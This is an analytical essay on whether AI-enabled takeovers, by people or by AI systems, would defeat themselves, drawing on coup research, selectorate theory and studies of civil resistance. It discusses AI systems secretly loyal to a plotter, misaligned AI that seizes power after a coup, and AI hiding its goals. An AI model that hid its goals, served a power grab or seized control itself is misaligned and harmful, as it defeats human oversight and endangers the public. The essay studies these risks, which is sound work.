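# Would an AI-enabled takeover defeat itself or need unlikely coordination?

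## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

An AI-enabled takeover is a seizure of control over a state, or over most of the world, that succeeds because of artificial intelligence (AI). If people hold the power gained, the takeover is human-led, and writers also call it a power grab. If AI systems hold it, the takeover is AI-led. Some people think neither kind could work, because a would-be ruler would need the cooperation of too many people, have to spend too much on preparations, or set loose forces that nobody can control.

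Whether the claim is true depends partly on what counts as a successful takeover. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist. They distinguish between acquiring power, using it to disempower most people, and entrenching it so that nobody can reverse the change. An obstacle might shorten an actor's hold on power without preventing the actor from acquiring it.

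### Forms of takeover

A coup is an illegal seizure of a government by force or the threat of force, usually by insiders, who in a military coup are officers. Tom Davidson, who studies coups at the research organisation Forethought, described their usual course in *46*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). A senior general sends units to occupy important buildings and announces victory, and people come to believe him as they notice that nobody is opposing the coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies hardly ever have coups.

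In an executive coup, a sitting head of government moves against the other branches of the state. Such a coup often comes at the end of backsliding, the step-by-step removal of checks on a leader from within the legal system. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He told Filan that it is hard to say when in such a process the coup took place.

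A private seizure of a state would come from outside the government, most plausibly from the head of a leading AI company. Forethought describes a fictional scenario in which a company's AI systems automate its research and then its factories. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive uses that industrial base to build an armed force. Forethought acknowledges in the same report that today the authorities would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge a national one.

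Dominance over other states is a larger prize than control of any single government. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes one route to it called "outgrowing the world", in which a country or company grows faster than everyone else for long enough to own more than 99 per cent of all resources. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output and the rest of the world does not grow at all. The country would reach 99 per cent after about 60 years at 10 per cent annual growth, or about 14 years at 50 per cent, and its rivals would have that time to react.

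In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales defines AI-led takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment.

Some of the people most worried about concentrated power expect something less abrupt. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi that she mainly pictures organisations with superior AI striking deals and turning public opinion against their opponents, rather than robot armies. In her picture, elections continue but matter less and less. This is a borderline case of "seizure", close to backsliding, and it is awkward for the sceptic because the argument that soldiers would refuse to fire doesn't apply to it.

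### Two meanings of "self-defeating"

A takeover attempt can defeat itself by causing the loss of something it needs to succeed. Suppose the head of an AI company uses the company's AI systems against the government, and the government responds by cutting the electricity to the data centres that run them. The attempt has then led to the shutdown of the systems it depended on.

People who seize power can also fail to keep it. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that took power by force, then met such widespread dissatisfaction across society that it handed government back to a more democratic regime. Forethought allows that people might also stage a coup with AI without realising that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Such a coup might work for a while, until the AI systems took power for themselves.

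This second kind of failure offers the public little comfort, because the old government is gone either way and whatever replaces the failed ruler may be worse.

A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* was more hopeful, arguing that if AI systems can take over a country and then hand it to the person who gave the order, that is some evidence that they obey. But the evidence arrives only after the coup, and systems that were waiting for a later chance to disobey would behave the same way.

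### The argument as a dilemma

The argument that every takeover must fail in one of these ways is reconstructed from parts found in the work of several writers, most of whom reject its conclusion.

1. Taking and keeping power involves a great deal of work (guarding, arresting, administering, producing), and either people or machines must do it.
2. A ruler who relies on people must coordinate them, and they may refuse.
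3. A ruler who relies on machines must first build or acquire them, at great cost.
4. The same ruler must then keep control of the machines, which is hard.
5. In both cases outsiders, such as courts, rival companies, other states and the public, can intervene before the takeover is complete.
6. In every case at least one of these obstacles either stops the attempt or takes the power away from its author.
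7. Therefore no AI-enabled takeover can give its author lasting power.

Few dispute that seizing power has required many people's help in the past. Hadshar told Qureshi that anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs large numbers of willing helpers, which limits how extreme the project can be. Stead and Hobbs list the historical limits in more detail: the generals and senior officials who could remove a leader, the workers and soldiers whose labour the state could not do without, rival countries, and the leader's own death. They expect AI to weaken such limits. The disagreement is over whether machines would end the dependence on human helpers or only replace it with a different dependence.

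The premise about outsiders contains several claims, each of which could be false on its own. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about AI systems in positions of control, lists them as assumptions. They are that people will stop a system that begins to act in ways they do not understand, that if they cannot, they will coordinate on something more drastic, such as shutting down large parts of the power grid, and that they will do this in time. The same conditions apply when a person gives the system its orders, but they are harder to meet if that person holds an office that entitles them to give orders.

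The dilemma is also less strict than it looks, because a ruler could combine a few willing people with some obedient machines and not need many of either. Davidson told Filan that it would be enough for roughly a tenth of an automated army's systems to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He offered this as an illustration, without data, but human coups have worked in a similar way, with a few battalions acting while the rest of the army stayed in barracks. A mixed force might equally well have both problems, with helpers who talk and machines that misbehave.

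The argument depends most on its sixth premise. The first five could all be true and a takeover could still succeed, because a rich enough actor can pay a high cost, refusals can be too few to matter, and outsiders can arrive too late. To get from "there are serious obstacles" to "no attempt can succeed", the sceptic has to show that the obstacles together block every route to a takeover.

### What the word "any" does

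The claim that any AI-enabled takeover would fail covers every actor, every route and every level of technology, so one workable route is enough to refute it. The scenarios that Forethought and 80,000 Hours have published show that the claim is not true by definition, but not that it is false, because a scenario can be free of contradictions and still not work in practice.

A weaker claim, that the obstacles make takeover less likely, is easier to defend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 20 independent attempts has a 2 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If the obstacles cut the chance per attempt to 0.2 per cent, the chance of at least one success falls to about 4 per cent. That would be a very large gain in safety, even though the universal claim would still be false.

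The opposite exaggeration is that nearly every route to takeover would work. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay on AI systems that might seek power for themselves, observes that classic analyses of AI risk lean heavily on the assumption that these systems could take over the world very easily and by many different paths. When the essay relaxes that assumption, an AI system's choice whether to attempt a takeover becomes much more complicated, and the same is true for human plotters. Between no route working and nearly every route working, there is a wide range of cases in which obstacles affect who tries, how, and with what odds.

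### Four ways a limit can work

A limit may rule out a route to takeover entirely. For example, nobody can stage a coup with a robot army before one exists. But limits like this depend on the state of technology, and the universal claim requires limits that still hold as technology advances.

Other limits make a takeover harder. Leaders who dismantle democratic checks have usually had to offer their supporters an ideology and plausible reasons for each step, as Davidson pointed out to Filan. This rules out the most brazen moves, but such leaders can still succeed, as happened in Venezuela.

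A limit that only delays a takeover helps only if others use the time to stop it. Forethought describes building a serious military force today as slow and visible. The visibility is what endangers the plotter, because a government that can see a private army forming has years to break it up. Forethought also expects AI to shorten the delay and make secrecy easier.

Finally, a limit may deter only a ruler who recognises it. 80,000 Hours suggests that worries about misalignment could make people less willing to attempt a power grab with AI, since the AI might turn on them. Such worries would hold back a cautious plotter, but not an overconfident one or one whose systems had given no sign of trouble. So this limit is weakest where the systems hide their goals best, which are also the systems that would be most dangerous to use.

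Only an obstacle that blocks every route to takeover would directly support the universal claim. Other obstacles can contribute in combination, as when a delay gives outsiders time to stop an attempt, but then the argument depends on what the outsiders do.

### The two sides

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups bases its warning on AI workforces openly loyal to one leader, AI systems secretly loyal to someone, and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but also lists reasons why power might stay distributed. Abilities such as persuasion may have a low ceiling, and automating AI research may not give any one developer a lasting lead. People who hold power now, including voters and the press in a democracy, will fight to keep it if they can tell what is going on. Hadshar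 accepts that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration and so has reason to resist it, but she doubts they would manage to coordinate.

The sceptics are less united. Some, such as Steckler in an essay about AI systems acting for themselves, doubt that AI could seize hard power, meaning control through armed force. The political scientist Fukuyama argues in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that AI cannot by itself build a new society. That may well be true, but a person who takes over an existing state has less to build, since the ministries, tax offices and police are already there. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI-driven extinction, leaves open whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, rather than doubting it.

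### What AI can do in late 2026

AI systems are strongest at work done on a computer, and the clearest change relevant to a takeover has been in hacking. In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own and, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, carry out multi-stage attacks. More capable models have followed. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to cause targeted political disruption, and that private companies now decide who may use them and who may prepare a defence. The ability to cause disruption is still far short of the ability to govern. Even the future "powerful AI" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes in *The Adolescence of Technology*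 would have no body. It could direct people and order materials, but people or robots would have to do the physical work. No state has robots that could replace its soldiers, and no government could run on AI systems without its officials. A takeover without human helpers is therefore impossible today, and the dispute is about systems that do not yet exist.

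## Why rulers have needed other people's obedience

One person can fight, guard or arrest very few others, so every ruler so far has relied on people to carry out orders. Writers have argued for more than four centuries about how much this limits rulers. If the reliance comes from the nature of power, anyone who takes over a country with AI will face the same limit, but if rulers have relied on people only because machines couldn't do the work, that reliance may end once machines can.

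### The idea that power rests on obedience

Étienne de La Boétie, a French judge, wrote an early and influential version of this idea in the 1550s in *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which he did not publish in his lifetime. He asks why whole peoples suffer plunder and cruelty from one man, with no army or barbarian horde to explain it. He answers that they let themselves be ruled, and that a tyrant falls without violence when people stop serving him. He thinks a tyrant needs force only at the start, because later generations grow up under tyranny and do willingly what their predecessors were forced to do.

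The last part of the essay is less hopeful. La Boétie argues there that tyranny rests on a network of people who profit from it, rather than on guards and sentries. A handful of favourites have several hundred dependants, who have several thousand of their own. On this account, a tyrant can do without most people's support as long as enough others gain from his rule and the rest stay passive.

Two centuries later Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, because they outnumber their rulers, and that rulers therefore have only the opinion of the governed to support them. He applied this even to military despotisms. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects against their will, but he had to lead his soldiers, the Mamluks, by their opinion.

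Hume uses "opinion" to mean people's beliefs that the government is useful, that it has a right to rule and that property belongs to those who hold it. He argues that fear could not replace these beliefs, because a single man's bodily force "can reach but a small way". People fear a tyrant only because they expect others to obey him. This reasoning applies to any ruler whose force consists of other people. It also depends on the physical limit on one man's strength, which Hume had no reason to think would change.

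The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a method in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that a ruler's authority, skilled staff, materials and means of punishment all come from people who can withhold them, and he listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, with historical examples of each. His argument concerns what a population could do if it acted together. Getting people to do so is a separate problem, since a regime can easily punish the few who refuse first.

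*On Violence* (Arendt, 1969) separates power from violence. Power, as Arendt defines it, is people's ability to act together, and it lasts only as long as the group does. Violence relies on implements, so a few well-armed people can to some extent do without numbers. She argues that a government always outmatches its own people in a contest of weapons, as long as soldiers and police are willing to use theirs. Once they are unwilling, the weapons may change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian revolution. She adds that even a tyrant who rules against everyone needs helpers in violence, though perhaps not many.

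Arendt writes that no government has ever relied on violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thinks only robot soldiers could change this, since they would remove the human factor and might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". In an earlier version of the essay, *Reflections on Violence* (1969), she repeated a forecast that such soldiers were a very few years away. The forecast was wrong, but her point was about what would follow if such soldiers existed.

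The exception is limited, because the push button gives its owner only the ability to destroy, and Arendt insists that violence can destroy power but never create it. A ruler with nothing but robots could force people to obey but would have no willing cooperation, and so no power in Arendt's sense. He would still have power as Stead and Hobbs define it, since he could get his way against resistance. A sceptic using Arendt's argument therefore has to show that rule by violence alone fails in practice. Arendt offers some evidence for this. She thinks Stalin's successors eased the terror because they saw that it would eventually paralyse the whole country. But that country ran on human labour, and terror did its damage through its effect on the people who had to do the work.

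In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz returned to the passage and treated armed drones as prototypes of Arendt's robot soldiers. He concedes that someone still has to build, program and maintain them, so no tyrant is fully independent. But he expects programmers and electricians to find their work far easier to justify than soldiers find arresting and killing dissenters. He gives no evidence for this beyond its plausibility. If he is right, a regime that replaced its soldiers would still need helpers, but they would be less inclined to refuse than soldiers.

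### Selectorate theory: how many supporters, and at what price

Hume and La Boétie explain why a ruler needs some people's support, but not how to work out how many supporters are needed or how much the ruler must give them. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, built a mathematical model for working out both.

The model starts from the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest group of these people whose support keeps the leader in office. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, and in a one-party state it may be the party's members. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives an example of a tiny selectorate, the 197 barons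 and the pope to whom the choice of a successor fell when Richard I of England died in 1199.

In each round the leader spends part of a budget R. She can buy public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, which benefit everybody, or private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to her coalition. If she buys x units of public goods at price p and gives each of her W supporters private goods worth g, she spends px + Wg and keeps the rest. A challenger then makes a rival offer. To win, he must draw away enough of her supporters to leave her with fewer than W, and gather at least W of his own.

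What the leader offers depends on W, the number of supporters she needs. Suppose she has $1,000, which would pay for a public good worth $20 to every resident. If she needs 10 supporters, she can give each of them $100, and they will prefer the money. If she needs 100, she can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two are worth the same to each of them. If she needs fewer than 50, she has little reason to govern for the public.

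Supporters have more reason to stay loyal when W/S is small. A supporter who helps a challenger into office cannot be sure of a place in the new coalition, because the challenger may prefer other people once he has won, and nobody can hold him to his promises. In the model, a defector's chance of a lasting place is W/S. If S is 100,000, that chance is 10 per cent with a winning coalition of 10,000 and 1 per cent with a coalition of 1,000. The supporter also has more to lose in the smaller coalition, since the ruler divides the available money among a tenth as many people.

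A simplified version of the model shows how this affects the ruler's costs. Suppose the state has $100 million a year, rulers can buy support only with private payments, and supporters value next year's payment at nine tenths of this year's. A challenger can promise to hand out the whole $100 million in his first year. After that he will pay no more than the old ruler did, and most of those who defected to him will get nothing. The old ruler survives by paying each supporter just enough that defecting isn't worthwhile. That amount is (R/W) ÷ (1 + 9(1 − W/S)), where R is the state's yearly revenue, W is the number of supporters a ruler needs, S is the number of people they are drawn from, and 9 is today's value, in dollars, of receiving $1 every year starting next year.

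| Winning coalition, with S = 100,000 | Defector's chance of a lasting place | Most a challenger can offer each supporter | Least the ruler must pay each supporter per year | Ruler's total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50% | $2,000 | $364 | $18.2 million |
| 10,000 | 10% | $10,000 | $1,099 | $11.0 million |
| 1,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $10,091 | $10.1 million |

The ruler with 1,000 essential supporters pays each about nine times as much as the ruler with 10,000 does, but spends less overall. Most of the saving comes between the first row and the second. Once a defector's chance is as low as 10 per cent, defection is so unattractive that lowering the chance further saves the ruler little.

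The same reasoning explains why a dictator might want a large selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that almost any Soviet citizen had a small chance of becoming politically prominent, so the ruling elite could easily replace anyone disloyal. A ruler who depends completely on a group of a thousand people can therefore depend very little on any particular member.

The statistical support for the theory is weaker than its logic. In the figures of the theory's originators, the measure of coalition size correlates almost perfectly with regime type at the extremes of democracy and autocracy (0.9995) and much less in between (0.63). This makes it hard to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of democracy's other features. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the technique behind the theory's main results suffers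 from omitted variable bias, meaning that it credits coalition size with what may be the effects of factors missing from the analysis. The originators published a retest in the same issue of the journal.

The model simplifies by counting every member of the selectorate equally, and for takeovers this matters more than the statistics. In a real crisis, the commander of a tank division counts for more than a banker. If that commander refuses to send in the tanks, the ruler may fall even though 999 of the 1,000 supporters remain loyal.

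### Who removes dictators

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted how authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008. He set aside those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process, such as an election or a vote by a ruling body. This left 316 leaders, and he could clearly establish how 303 of them lost office.

| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
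|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here are members of the dictator's inner circle, the government or the forces of repression, so removal by insiders includes more than military coups. The pattern holds when Svolik excludes dictators who lasted less than a year, who may have been easier to remove.

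These figures support the claim that a ruler's own helpers are the greatest danger to him. They are less encouraging for the public, because a dictatorship can outlast its ruler. The 205 include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali's removal of his predecessor in Tunisia in 1987, and both dictatorships continued. The count also covers only leaders who fell by irregular means, and it doesn't measure how many orders soldiers and officials obeyed before those leaders fell.

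Some dictators escape even this check. Svolik explains that allies can restrain a dictator only by threatening to replace him, and that they hesitate to rebel when they are unsure of success. A dictator can exploit this hesitation by taking a little power at a time. If several such steps succeed, he becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer credibly threaten. Joseph Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, and an uprising ended Muammar Qaddafi's rule, so none of them fell to his inner circle. Svolik expects such careers to be rare, but these happened without AI, and they show that a ruler who needs helpers may still give them no say over what he does.

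### What ordinary people can do

The best-known test of popular resistance is Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which compares violent and nonviolent campaigns. It covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to end a regime, expel a foreign occupier or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it had a discernible effect and reached its stated goal within two years of its end. By this measure, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of violent ones.

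Stephan and Chenoweth found that when a regime used violence against a campaign, defections by the regime's security forces more than quadrupled the campaign's chances of success. They counted a defection only when the forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, and ignored routine desertion by individuals. They had expected nonviolent methods to produce more defections than violent ones, but found no significant effect.

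The size of a campaign may explain more about why security forces defect. Levine's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a summary of the book that Chenoweth and Stephan later published, gives a defection rate of 60 per cent for the larger nonviolent campaigns. Large and varied movements are more likely to include people with personal ties to the police and the army. Some of the influence may also run the other way, with soldiers changing sides because they can see that a campaign is about to win.

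The data have weaknesses that could affect the comparison between nonviolent and violent campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that a nonviolent movement crushed early may never enter the records, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it is. They circulated their list among experts to find missing failures. The nonviolent cases also come from the literature on nonviolent movements, while most of the violent ones come from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Violent campaigns thus had to reach a certain scale of fighting to be counted, with no equivalent threshold for nonviolent ones.

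Success rates have since fallen. In an interview for Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth said that about 50 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded over the long run, but only 33 per cent in the most recent eight years, using preliminary data up to 2017. Violent campaigns have done even worse, with only 8 per cent succeeding since 2010, according to her research as reported in Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*.

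Chenoweth's essay *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline to cleverer responses by states and to changes in the movements themselves. The average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3 per cent since 2010. According to Peace Science Digest, regimes used lethal force against 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, up from 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006.

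Governments got better at surviving protest while their soldiers and police were still human. Any estimate of whether popular resistance would stop a future takeover should start from the recent success rate of about one in three. Even that rate covers only campaigns large and organised enough for researchers to count.

### Soldiers who refused and soldiers who fired

In a crisis, a ruler's survival can depend on whether a few units obey. In Romania in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest to condemn riots elsewhere, and the crowd turned on him. He offered higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force. Svolik recounts that Ceaușescu was under arrest within three days and was executed after a summary military trial.

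The August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow failed almost as quickly, even though its leaders included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. They detained President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea and sent tanks into the capital. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, defied them from the parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect him. Some units went over to Yeltsin. Alpha, the KGB unit trained for such assaults, declined to storm the building. The plotters gave up after three days.

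In Beijing two years earlier, a general's refusal had made no such difference. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, one of the country's best formations, would not lead his troops against the demonstrators in and around Tiananmen Square. The leadership needed only a substitute who would obey. Xu's superiors replaced him, and his army went in without him, along with units from other parts of the country. Soldiers killed at least several hundred people.

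Syria's government survived mass refusal for much longer. When protests began in 2011, Bashar al-Assad's forces fired on the crowds. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted during the civil war that followed, many of them conscripts from the Sunni majority. The units that mattered most to Assad, such as the Republican Guard and the Fourth Division, drew heavily on his own Alawite minority and largely held together. Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and, from 2015, the Russian air force supplied much of the military strength he could no longer raise at home.

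In a 2013 essay for the Hannah Arendt Center, Berkowitz judged that Assad had kept his power but that it was irreparably diminished. The damage took eleven more years to bring him down. In late 2024 rebels advanced from the north to Damascus in less than two weeks, while Assad's allies were busy with other wars and much of his army would no longer fight. The case fits Arendt's claim that a ruler who substitutes violence for support weakens his own power. It also shows that a ruler weakened this way can hold on for years, and that other people can suffer greatly in the meantime.

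These four cases suggest some conditions under which soldiers refuse orders, though they are too few to establish why soldiers refuse. In Moscow, officers could obey an elected president instead of the plotters. Soldiers in Beijing had no such alternative once the hardliners had won the argument inside the party. Many of Assad's Alawite officers expected revenge against their community if he lost. Soldiers in all of these armies were probably reluctant to shoot civilians, but that reluctance was decisive only where they also thought they could survive refusing.

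### How few helpers were enough

These cases support an objection to the theory of consent. If a regime can survive when most of its people want it gone, the population's consent was never the real limit on its power. Rulers needed the loyalty of an armed minority, which they could buy or secure by recruiting from a group that shared their fate.

Selectorate theory expresses the same point in numbers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe Saddam Hussein's winning coalition as the Republican Guard and his clan from Tikrit, although every adult in Iraq could vote. King Leopold's coalition in the Congo in the late nineteenth century was the Force Publique, the armed force he used to extract the territory's wealth. In the worked example above, the coalition of 1,000 would be 0.005 per cent of a country of 20 million.

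Arendt accepts much of this. She attributes slave owners' rule over people who outnumbered them to solidarity among the masters, and does not suggest that the slaves consented. She also thinks Gandhi's nonviolent resistance would have ended in massacre and submission if it had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. The British had good reasons for restraint that were unrelated to any shortage of soldiers willing to shoot.

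A narrow base has its own dangers, however. Paine calculates that groups with a share of power in the central government are 2.2 times as likely as excluded groups to carry out a successful coup, which gives a dictator a reason to keep rivals out. But excluding them can also weaken the centre and create a strong threat from outside, either from the excluded elites or from others who see an opening. Assad's regime had this problem throughout the war. Its loyal units could defend the cities that mattered most to the government, but were too few to hold the whole country.

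A small coalition also governs through many people outside it. Tax collectors, railway workers and farmers do not have to support the ruler, and most of them comply out of habit or fear, or because they expect everyone else to. Their obedience is easier to get than a guard's loyalty because it requires less of them, but the country would be of little use to the ruler if they all stopped working.

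Needing other people's obedience did limit rulers, but less than La Boétie's appeal to whole peoples implies. The limit was mainly the chance that some thousands of armed people and officials would refuse orders when nobody could replace them in time. A plotter with AI would therefore need machines to replace only enough of the people whose refusal could stop him, rather than every clerk and farmer.

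### From human force to machines

In every case in this record, from the Mamluks to Assad's Fourth Division, the ruler's force consisted of people. Whether future rulers will also need people depends on why past rulers did. Hume's explanation was that one man's strength does not reach far. A weapon that found, chose and attacked its targets on one person's orders, without a crew, would remove that reason for needing other people.

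A sceptic can answer that people have announced the end of revolutions before. Arendt quotes Franz Borkenau, who concluded from the defeat of the Spanish revolution in the 1930s that modern military machinery had ended the age when revolutions could run their own course. Successful revolutions still followed. She explains that governments had always had far better weapons than their subjects, so further improvements hardly mattered, and that the outcome depended on whether soldiers would use those weapons.

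That explanation is also why the earlier false alarms are poor evidence about autonomous weapons. Tanks, bombers and machine guns made soldiers deadlier but did not replace them. The crews in Moscow could stop their tanks, and in Hungary the arms could pass to the rebels. The crews' choices decided those contests, so we cannot infer from their results how a contest without crews would end.

None of this makes a ruler with a machine army secure. There have been no machine armies, so we cannot learn from history whether they would obey, whether their engineers would cooperate or how long a country would function under them. It is still true that no ruler has ever managed without willing helpers, but those rulers all relied on human force, so their record does not by itself show that no ruler could. The sceptic must also argue that machines will be as hard to command as soldiers are, or that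 a ruler with an obedient army would still need people for something else that they could refuse to give.

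## Coordinating a takeover and coordinating against it

The soldiers who refused to fire on crowds in Bucharest and Moscow had to judge whether they would survive refusing, which depended on what other soldiers would do. An officer deciding whether to join a coup and a citizen deciding whether to resist one face the same problem. People trying to stop a takeover therefore have to coordinate too, although the sceptic treats coordination mainly as an obstacle for plotters. AI could help or hinder coordination on either side.

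### Coups as coordination games

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. He listed 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded, and interviewed Ghanaian officers who had taken part in coups or opposed them.

Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, compares this account with two older ones. The strategist Edward Luttwak treated a coup as a battle, which the more competent side wins. Singh objects that neither side wants to ruin the country it hopes to rule, so the losers usually surrender or flee before much fighting. Other writers treat a coup as an election among officers, in which each backs the side he agrees with. But most of the officers Singh interviewed said their politics had little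 to do with their choice. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers' sake.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* identifies the "battle of the sexes" as the formal model behind Singh's account. In the textbook version, a couple disagree about how to spend the evening, but each would rather go along with the other's plan than go out alone. Officers may likewise disagree about who should govern, but nearly all would rather accept the other side's government than fight their colleagues.

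This is why the general in Davidson's account of a typical coup announces that he has won, a claim that becomes true if enough officers believe it. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Sutton's (2016) review of *Seizing Power*. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh summarises the broadcast that plotters make after seizing a radio station as "we have already succeeded".

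Singh also found that a coup's chance of success rises with the rank of its leaders. He thinks this is because an announcement that the army has taken over is easier to believe from a chief of staff than from a captain. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar gap in a newer list of 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, while other officers succeeded in 29 per cent. Albrecht and his co-authors sorted plotters by political position rather than by rank alone, so they count Colonel Nasser's move against General Naguib in Egypt in 1954 as an elite coup because Nasser already sat on the ruling council.

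These figures cover only coups by military officers. Still, they suggest that a head of state would have an advantage over the head of an AI company, because officials and soldiers already expect one another to follow a head of state's orders.

### An officer's choice

An example with invented numbers shows how expectations can outweigh preferences. Suppose an officer gains 10 if he ends up on the winning side and loses 20 if he ends up on the losing side. If he stays with the government, he also gets d, the value he places on loyalty to it. If he dislikes the government, d is negative.

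Let p be the officer's estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds. Joining it is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. Staying loyal is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p + d, or 10 − 30p + d. Joining is better only if p is greater than 1/2 + d/60.

| Officer's attitude to the government | d | Joins only if he puts the coup's chance above |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes it | −12 | 30% |
| Indifferent | 0 | 50% |
| Likes it | 12 | 70% |
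| Strongly attached to it | 24 | 90% |

An officer who likes the government will help to overthrow it if he thinks the coup has an 80 per cent chance of success, and one who dislikes it will help to defend it if he thinks the chance is only 20 per cent. If every officer in an army had d = 12, a coup could therefore succeed or fail depending on what they expect, without any change in what they want. Only an officer with d above 30 would stay loyal to a government he was sure would fall.

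Harsher penalties make loyalty matter less. If the winning side gains G and the losing side loses L, the threshold becomes 1/2 + d/(2(G + L)). Raising L from 20 to 80 lowers the threshold for an officer with d = 12 from 70 per cent to about 57 per cent. He likes the government as much as before, but losing is now so dangerous that he thinks mostly about who will win.

*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models a related effect. When the winners purge the losers, undecided officers hurry to pick a side instead of waiting. A reputation for savagery therefore helps plotters, but only up to a point, because officers will not want to join a junta they fear too much.

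The example leaves out the option of staying in the barracks, which usually favours the plotters.

### Where loyalty and law still matter

Singh concludes that ideology does not matter during a coup. Orbach disagrees, citing the February 1936 revolt in Japan. Junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo with more than a thousand soldiers, and for a few hours undecided commanders seemed to be leaning their way. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if his generals did not act. Because Japanese officers regarded the emperor's authority as divine, nobody with influence could keep supporting the rebels.

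The emperor's order can be read as a large increase in d. But it also changed what each officer expected the others to do, since everyone knew that everyone else revered the emperor. A shared belief about who has the right to command can therefore decide a coup by determining what officers expect of each other. This helps a lawful government against rebellious officers, but it helps less against an executive coup, where the plotter is the person with the recognised right to command.

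Control of broadcasting has not always been enough either. In Turkey in July 2016, soldiers seized the state broadcaster and another television channel. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public by mobile phone, crowds surrounded the soldiers' tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. In Ghana in 1967, by Singh's own account, plotters had the advantage in messaging until loyal mid-level officers arrested them. The Strategy Bridge calls this an odd case for Singh to cite for his theory.

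The statistical evidence also has more than one explanation. Sutton points out that senior officers may win because they command more troops rather than because people believe them. Orbach notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Capozza observes that plotters choose when to act. If they wait until their odds justify the risk, a success rate of about one half reflects the risk they will accept and is little evidence of how well governments can resist. AI that improved plotters' odds might then lead to more attempts without raising the share that succeed.

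### Why large plots leak

A coup needs publicity once it has started, but before that it needs secrecy. If each member of a plot independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, through betrayal or carelessness, the chance that a plot with n members stays secret is 0.99ⁿ.

| Members who know the plan | Chance that it stays secret |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 |

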